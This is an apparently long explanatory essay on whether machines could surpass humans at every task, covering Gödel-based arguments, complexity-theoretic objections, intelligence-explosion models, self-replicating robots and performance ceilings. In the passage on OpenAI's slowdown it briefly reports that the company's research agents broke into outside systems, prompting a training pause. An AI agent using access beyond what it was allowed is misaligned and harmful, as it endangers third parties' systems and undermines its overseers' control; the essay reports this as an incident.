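A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a computer to follow. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a statement G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, it would be inconsistent. So the system has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

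The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. Any computer that proves theorems follows some formal system, so there is a G that it can't prove. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and concluded that no computer can equal a mathematician. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further, most fully in 1994, and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce.

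The usual reply is that the mathematician sees only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer that follows the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a short list of axioms, but a system that captured everything a mathematician's brain can do would be too complicated for anyone to inspect and be sure that it contained no contradiction. Human reasoning may not be consistent either, since mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. A computer can also add G as a new axiom, although the enlarged system will then have a G of its own.

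If human reasoning amounts to a consistent formal system, Gödel's limit applies to people too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results to language models, accepts this and treats the limit as universal. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied the Gödel argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which uses the theorem and quantum mechanics to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person.

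Chalmers has another reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same quantum processes, though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes Lucas's argument matter less, though it doesn't refute it. A Lean proof is a derivation inside a formal system, and Gödel's theorem never ruled out such a proof. But even if mathematicians have an insight that computers lack, a computer didn't need it to help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove. Hardly any jobs require people to recognise truths that their own reasoning can't prove, either.

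### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Smith said that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule*, 2022).

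William Rapaport reconstructs their argument in four main steps. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

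They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or the stock market. Simon's (2023) review of the book lists seven features they attribute to such systems. These include parts that come and go and change their functions, a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and a shifting boundary between the system and its surroundings. The system is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

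Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith often claim only that no existing mathematics can model the brain, which leaves open whether future mathematics could. He also doubts that machines need models as good as they demand. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would already be better at driving.

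They reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. In their view, mathematics can describe only regularities, and nobody has a model of the brain, however rough, not even one of how a parrot solves a new problem. So the dispute comes down to whether building an intelligent machine requires a predictive model of an existing brain.

Simon argues that a builder could make something of the same type as a brain without copying a particular brain. Similarly, forecasters may be unable to say exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. A simple mathematical example shows the difference. Start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace x with 4x(1 − x). Two sequences whose starting values differ by a millionth will usually have nothing in common after about 20 steps, so nobody can use a slightly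 wrong measurement of the starting value to predict a sequence for long. Yet in almost every sequence, a third of the values fall below 0.25 in the long run. Someone could therefore easily make a sequence with that property without being able to copy an existing one for long.

Evolution made brains without a model of how they work, and parents still do. Machine learning is similar. The Noetix team, for example, trained its sprinter without a model of any runner's nervous system.

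Landgrebe and Smith answer that any machine engineers build is a "logic system", which can imitate some of a complex system's output but can't be a complex system itself. Simon doubts this too, arguing that neural networks show several of the seven features during training and that lab-grown clusters of living nerve cells certainly qualify. But the distinction may not matter to the claim that machines can do every task, because a machine whose results are as good as a person's can do the task whether or not it is complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

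Evidence since the first edition in 2022 is mixed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved a problem whose answer was not in any training data, which counts against the idea that AI systems can only reproduce familiar patterns. But Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to do well in fields with strict rules, such as mathematics. Their harder examples include looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply. Chatbots can write witty replies, but no robot can yet look after children in a playground.

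### A proof that learning is intractable

Another objection comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a kind of computation, but try to prove that building a human-like mind by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic amount of time or computing power.

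If a method takes n³ steps to solve a problem of size n, it takes a million steps at size 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ at that size, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future, and her data contain no errors. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition with a probability that isn't negligible:

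Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The small margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n or 1/n². If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 5.1% of the time.

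The team proves that even this is intractable by linking it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable:

- Each item in Hirahara's problem is a string of bits with a label, either 0 or 1. There are only two possibilities. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.
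- Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Someone could run it several times on Hirahara's items and test the resulting programs on new ones.
- If the best program beat chance, the labels would be predictable. If not, they wouldn't be.
- That would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like in casual tests but is very wrong in rigorous ones.

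Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that Hirahara's problem is intractable but disputes that this proves learning human behaviour is intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for every such distribution.

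To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a task programs have done well since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Some distributions are unlearnable. For example, no amount of data would help if each behaviour were the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can compute such functions with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the data might then also include the written steps, or computer code for the function, which would make learning much easier. If someone hid that information, the learning problem would be impossible but uninteresting.

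A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their design suits natural pictures. Children learn to act like people from far fewer examples than a chatbot uses, because evolution gave them a suitable starting point. At least one kind of learner can therefore learn human behaviour, and Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't find another.

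Even a correct proof would apply only to imitating people, and machines can be better than people without behaving like them. AlphaGo's successor surpassed people at Go without any human games to imitate. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers couldn't build a mind out of separately learned abilities, because assembling them would be intractable. But a collection of specialist machines could do every task without forming one mind, as long as people or another machine sent each task to the right specialist.

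The team also wrote that the performance of AI systems can't scale up, but on many tasks it has. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, for example, less than a year after the paper appeared. Such results make the theorem a poor guide to which tasks AI systems will master, though they don't test whether the systems behave like people.

### Tasks that need a human doer

*Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a blog post from the research project REINS, claims that present kinds of computer will never write good poems, do philosophy, show compassion, mourn or understand mathematics, among other things. Readers can judge whether a poem is good without knowing who wrote it, so a machine could in principle succeed. Mourning is different because it isn't work with a result, and nobody can do it on another person's behalf, though a robot could arrange the funeral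 and write a moving eulogy.

In some activities, who does the work is part of what people want, so the same work done by another person or a machine wouldn't count.

| Activity | Work that a machine might do | What the machine would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the Olympic 100 metres | Run the distance faster than anyone | Eligibility, because the race is to find the fastest person |
| Consenting to surgery | Predict what the patient will decide | The patient's authority over their own body |
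| Serving on a jury | Weigh the evidence and reach a verdict | Standing as one of the defendant's peers |
| Being someone's parent | Feed, comfort and teach the child | The relationship, and the legal duties that go with it |

These activities differ in how firmly they exclude machines. Lawmakers could allow a machine on a jury if they thought it reached fairer verdicts, though some defendants would object that they no longer had a jury of their peers. Athletics officials could also change their rules to admit robots, but a race would then no longer be a way to find the fastest person.

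Only the patient, or someone with the legal right to decide for them, can consent to surgery. A neighbour can't, even one who knows exactly what the patient wants, so consent isn't a skill at which people are better than machines.

Parenthood is the least clear case. Adoptive parents become parents through law and years of care, without a biological link. A nanny may do much of the same work without becoming a parent. If a machine raised a child, people would have to decide whether the care made it a parent, and doing the work better wouldn't settle the question.

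Surveys of AI researchers exclude these cases by definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that excluded tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans", such as serving on a jury. The 2019 wording excludes more, because a law can reserve a task for people even if they have no natural advantage at it. If that law were repealed, the survey's definition would include the task.

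No machine can be the fastest human, so the claim that machines will surpass people at everything is trivially false unless it includes an exception like Musk's for "being human." The exception limits the claim to results, and whether a machine could do a juror's reasoning better than a juror remains a real question.

The exception probably covers few tasks. Most work produces something that people can use without caring who made it, such as a welded car door, a sorted parcel or a correct tax return. Even in a hospital, the patient's consent takes a few minutes, while the tests, surgery and nursing take days. People may still value the company of the workers in these jobs, but that is a separate service from the stitches or the scan.

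The exception could matter more by value, because people sometimes pay for a human to do something even when a machine does it better. In December 2024, for example, more than 27 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for the world chess title and a prize fund of $2.5 million. A chess program on a phone could have beaten either of them, but spectators wanted to see which person would win, and no engine can supply that. But chess is a contest, and few customers would pay for a person to sort parcels slightly worse than a robot.

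People disagree about whether companionship requires a human. When the maker of Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, restricted romantic and sexual conversations in February 2023, some users described real grief. They had accepted a machine in a role that many people would reserve for a person. People who choose such apps aren't typical, and their grief doesn't show that the chatbot was as good for them as a human friend would have been. But companionship can't be put on a fixed list of tasks that only humans can do, because a machine already provides it for some people.

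## Why would progress continue past the human level?

Even if machines can match people at every task, they may not surpass them. People who expect machines to do so usually argue that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level, that machines will design better machines, that robots will build more robots, and that competitors will keep paying for improvements.

### Is the human level a natural stopping place?

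The simplest argument has three premises:

1. Evolution set the level of human ability under limits that machines escape.
2. At most tasks, that level is well short of the best possible performance.
3. Engineers who have a method that brings machines to the human level can usually improve the method.
4. Therefore, machines that reach the human level at a task will usually pass it.

Human brains evolved under several physical limits. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An adult's food supplies about 100 watts, of which the brain gets about 20. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. An H100, the chip whose raw processing power Epoch AI compared with a brain's, can draw 700 watts. The brain is therefore much more efficient, but engineers can plug in more chips more easily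 than our ancestors could find more food.

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human player. They gained about 43 Elo points a year on average until 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020, with no sign of a barrier at the champion's level.

The premise about improving the method is the most doubtful. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by trying harder. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

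Learning by imitation may be an exception. Training a network only to reproduce what people do doesn't push it to do better than they do. AlphaGo's successor avoided this limit by learning from its own wins and losses. Nobody has an equally clear score for comforting a frightened patient. A machine that learns such work by copying nurses could stop improving at their level, although it might still be cheaper or available at night.

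### The last invention

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might drive their own progress. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people could. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected one to be built by 2000.

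Good's argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at all mental work, so it can't show that such a machine will exist. Chalmers turned it into a series of steps. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

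Chalmers uses mathematical induction to argue that AI more intelligent than people (AI+) would lead to AI far more intelligent than people (AI++). Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110. If that machine is also at least 10% better than people at designing intelligent machines, it can build one that scores 121. If the same holds for each new machine, the third would score 133, and the 49th would score more than 100 times as high as people.

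The crucial assumption is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. If that means a hundredfold gain, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations.

The example also assumes a meaningful scale. Chess engines gain Elo points at a fairly steady rate, so their progress is roughly linear in Elo. It is exponential when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent, because equal Elo gains multiply those odds by equal factors. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The argument is interesting only if it works on a scale where large gains correspond to large differences in what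 a machine can do.

He also offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence, which avoids Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence isn't a single scale. This version needs one skill that improves itself, such as programming, and other skills that improve along with it. Its weak point is the connection between the skills, because machines could become far better at programming without getting any better at nursing.

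Chalmers replies that the programming machine doesn't have to be a good nurse, as long as it can create one. A machine with no hands, for instance, could design a robot with good ones. But the designer would still need to check whether the new nurse did the job well. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that today's designs and training would succeed at every kind of intellectual work even with unlimited computing power, because much recent progress has depended on tasks whose results a computer can check.

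### When endless gains add up to little

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious reason why the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Progress would then never stop, but the total gain would stay small.

The table below compares three machines that start at 1 and gain 10% in the first generation. The first machine gains 10% every generation. The second machine's gain halves each generation. The third machine's gain is 10% divided by the generation number, so it shrinks more slowly, to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and 2%.

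| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% ÷ generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

The first machine eventually passes any given level. The second improves in every generation but never exceeds about 1.214 times its starting level. The third also eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 billion to reach ten times its starting level. Whether shrinking gains impose a limit therefore depends on how fast they shrink. If each generation took a year, the difference between the second and third machines would matter very little to anyone alive today.

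Whether a robot's progress has a limit also depends on how we measure it. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of its tasks and its failure rate halves every year. After ten years, it completes an average of about 100,000 tasks between failures instead of 100, and that number keeps doubling without limit. Its success rate, however, has risen from 99% to 99.999% and can never pass 100%.

Chalmers doubts that returns will diminish so quickly. He points out that fairly small differences in human design ability seem to lead to large differences in results. For example, Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and engineering, and nobody can say what percentage more intelligent he was than the average person. Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence increased only a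 limited amount, much faster machines would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### How long each generation takes

Some forecasters predict a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, a date by which progress becomes infinite. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff showed how this could happen in theory. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The computers then do the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

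Ord proves that this result requires the time each generation takes to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Even small gains per generation can then add up to infinity by a certain date, whereas no gains are large enough if the total time is infinite.

Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's story can take less than a month. The first five doublings would take just under four years, and after that speed would double once a month. By the end of the fifth year it would be about 260,000 times its starting value, but it would never become infinite.

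Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but finding better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Fast rounds improve only the parts of the system they change, so their gains would soon run out if everything else stayed the same. Robots add slow rounds, because someone has to build a new hand and use it for months to learn whether it lasts.

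He thinks progress might therefore go through several phases. It would grow exponentially while people did the research, speed up as machines took over, settle into faster exponential growth once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. The final level would depend on physical and mathematical limits, some of which may be far above the human level.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

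The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the early phases would be so fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that philosophers who predict an explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. According to *Summary*, an online outline of the paper, two of his reasons are that predicting a long period of exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

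The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the second effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Ord sets out a standard economic model of this effect:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth of A falls as A rises, but A still grows forever because the model has no upper limit on technology.

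AI could change the result by becoming the researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing power, the number of AI researchers is C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, percentage growth now speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Put more simply, the question is whether doubling research effort makes the software at least twice as good. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research on algorithms leave the answer uncertain, with a good chance that it is yes.

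Bloom's example suggests that such a loop can continue even as ideas get much harder to find. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had done the research themselves, their growing power would have more than made up for its growing difficulty.

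That calculation leaves out the chip factories, which also became far more expensive, and a researcher made of software can't build one by thinking faster. Ord adds that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will explode, because the returns can change later. Thorstad's objection therefore remains strong against confident predictions of a rapid explosion, but it is much weaker against the claim that progress will continue slowly past the human level, because technology still improves forever in the model he would use to show that ideas get harder to find.

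### Has the loop begun?

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

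These figures measure help with research, and it is hard to infer the speed of progress from them. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The company's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they had more computing power as well as better agents.

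OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps and agents make nine of them 100 times faster. The project now takes as long as 1.09 of the original steps, so it is about nine times faster. Making those nine steps a million times faster would only make the project about ten times faster. To speed it up further, someone has to automate the last step.

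Deciding what to try may be the last step of AI research in which people lead at OpenAI. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

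An outside test supports the view that judgment is the weak point. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to write their own papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

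The best test of the loop is whether models are improving faster. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models tracked on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index of AI abilities have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may cover different models, but if they are comparable, progress is about 17% faster. That is small next to an 11-fold rise in the agents' working time, but much of that rise happened within the last few months, so its effect on new models may not have appeared yet.

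AI now helps to build AI, but nobody has shown that each generation brings a proportionate gain in the next. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that the problems in tests of AI research ability are often unlike those at the frontier. Experiments that compare researchers' output with and without AI are also very hard to run.

### Robots that build robots

Machines still need people to reproduce, as Samuel Butler noted, but in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that this is not logically necessary. A machine can build a copy of itself without containing a plan of itself that includes a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

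Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. One part of his machine builds whatever a plan describes, and another copies the plan without interpreting it. Given a plan for both parts, the machine follows it to build a new machine, then copies the plan and puts the copy inside. The new machine can then do the same. Living cells use DNA in a similar way, following it to make proteins and also copying it.

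Von Neumann let his machine pick up finished parts from a store around it. Real robots would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the parts. *AI industrial takeoff*, by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly all this equipment could reproduce itself without human labour. If factories and robots worth $100 billion could produce another $100 billion of factories and robots in a year, the stock would double every year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes from American data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year.

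*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a faster estimate based on profits. It supposes that a $100,000 humanoid earns a return of 200% a year. The robot would pay for itself within six months, so if owners spent all the returns on more robots, the number of robots would double in that time. To earn $200,000 a year, a robot working around the clock would have to bring in about $23 an hour after costs. But wages wouldn't stay constant as robots multiplied. If robot labour sold for $1 an hour, the price Aschenbrenner's fund expects at scale, the same robot would earn at most $8,760 a year and take more than 11 years to pay for itself. Robots would have to become much cheaper for the doubling to continue at that pace.

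Robots also wear out, so they have to build replacements before they can add to their number. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a threshold:

P = (r/δ) × e^(Ka)

Each robot helps to make r new robots a year, and a share δ of robots retires each year. The number of robots, a, is in billions, and K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as a grows. Robot production sustains and expands itself only if P is greater than 1.

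Suppose that robots last five years on average, so δ is 0.2, and that K is zero. If each robot accounts for 0.1 new robots a year, P is 0.5 and the population shrinks unless people keep building more. If each accounts for 0.3, P is 1.5 and the population grows by 10% a year, doubling in about seven years. If K is instead 0.1, P rises above 1 once there are about 7 billion robots, even if it starts at 0.5.

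No one knows the real values, because robots don't yet do enough of the work for anyone to measure them. Zaccone and colleagues' baseline leaves out self-reproduction and assumes 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, figures taken from other people's estimates and projections. If the trend continued, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, against about 10 billion people. If robot labour also made a modest contribution after 2050, humanoids would outnumber people from around 2090. That date is a weak forecast because it varies widely with the assumptions.

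Binder's estimate has a more basic limitation as evidence that robots will surpass people at everything. It assumes that machines can already do all the work of an industrial economy. In 2026, robots succeed at few unfamiliar tasks, so people would still have to do many supply-chain jobs, which would limit how fast the rest could expand. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, similarly argued that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion*, another post in Binder's series, suspected that chip production would be the main bottleneck but thought it unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth.

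Increasing the number of robots doesn't by itself improve them. Building ten billion robots that can't work a zip wouldn't give any of them that skill. Reproduction helps robots improve only if their work also produces useful experience, as Moravec hoped it would in his market spiral, or enough money or computing power to develop better designs.

### Who pays for the next improvement?

A company that sells machines has no reason to stop improving them when they reach the human level. Its customers will compare its robots with a rival's, and a slightly better robot can win the sale even if both are far better than any person. Chess programmers, for example, have not needed stronger engines to beat people since 2006, but they still want to beat other engines.

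Competition between countries works in a similar way. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff generally thought the government would not prevent it despite the risks, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, covers why competition makes it unstable for anyone to choose slow growth.

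But competition rewards companies only for improvements that customers want. Customers will pay for a robot that drops one parcel a day instead of ten, but few would notice the difference between one dropped parcel a year and one every ten years. At that point, the robot's makers would do better to cut its price or teach it another job. They therefore have a reason to extend robots to more tasks, but performance at a single task may stop improving long before it reaches any physical limit.

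People might also choose to stop. Chalmers considered a lack of motivation, including deliberate prevention, a more likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion than a disaster or a shortage of resources. The machines might not be inclined to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into outside systems. In August it required researchers to run one model, Astra, only in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power they used for training experiments on models of that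 class fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Slowing one model therefore did little to reduce the total amount of training. A general slowdown would have to cover every leading company, and each would gain by being the first to break it.

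## Are there ceilings that no machine can pass?

Many tasks have a ceiling, a best possible result that no machine can improve on, even if companies keep paying for better machines forever. Some ceilings come from logic, others from mathematics or physics. Machines can't surpass people by much at tasks where people are already close to the ceiling, but where it is far above them, machines could keep improving for so long that the limit hardly matters.

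### Games that end in a draw

An adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in a few minutes, and two perfect players always draw. A machine, however intelligent, can match a careful person at this game but never beat one.

Draughts has the same kind of ceiling, though computers took much longer to find it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the 8×8 game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until play reached those positions. It could skip most of the game's 500 billion billion positions, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one safe reply to each of the opponent's moves.

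People had already come close to that ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and 1995. In 1994 he drew six games in a row with the Alberta program, Chinook, before withdrawing because of illness. A program that never loses can still get better at beating weaker players by steering them into positions where they tend to go wrong, but this doesn't help against a perfect opponent.

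Nobody has solved chess, though Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. No existing computer could finish that search. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build one that could, but probably not enough to build one that could do the same for Go.

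Top chess programs seem to be near a ceiling, because they draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. A small advantage isn't enough to win at chess. For example, a king and bishop can't force checkmate against a lone king. One side has to make a fairly large mistake before the other can win, and the best programs rarely make one. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start many games from lopsided openings and have each program play both sides.

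Draws also limit how far one program's rating can rise above another's. If a perfect program beat today's best in two games out of 100 and drew the rest, it would score 51%, and the Elo formula would put it only 7 points ahead. In 2020 the best program was already almost 700 points ahead of the best person. So the ceiling in chess is far above people but may not be far above the best programs.

### The cost of multiplying grids of numbers

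The neural networks that run chatbots and robots use most of their computing to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent, 3, measures how fast the work grows, so doubling n multiplies the work by 2³, or eight.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 grids of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. Programmers can cut larger grids into blocks and apply the method repeatedly, so doubling the number of rows takes seven times as many multiplications. The total therefore grows as the number of rows raised to the power of about 2.81. For grids with 1,024 rows, the textbook method needs 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's needs 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

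The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, or ω. By 2026 researchers had shown that ω was below 2.371339. The only known lower bound was 2, because any method has to deal with n² numbers, and researchers often guessed that ω was exactly 2 (Alman and Li, 2026).

They were wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, and on November 24 it released another that ω is at least 9/4. The exponent is therefore exactly 2.25, so for large grids doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76 at best. The October proof didn't construct a method that reaches this limit, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit one that gets arbitrarily close to it.

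The lower bound works by contradiction, as Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains:

- One way to check a list for repeated items is to sort it and compare neighbours, and engineers can build a circuit that does this.
- A multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such circuits into one.
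- Repeating the compression would produce a circuit smaller than the minimum size that the proof establishes for checking such lists.
- No such circuit can exist, so neither can the multiplication method.

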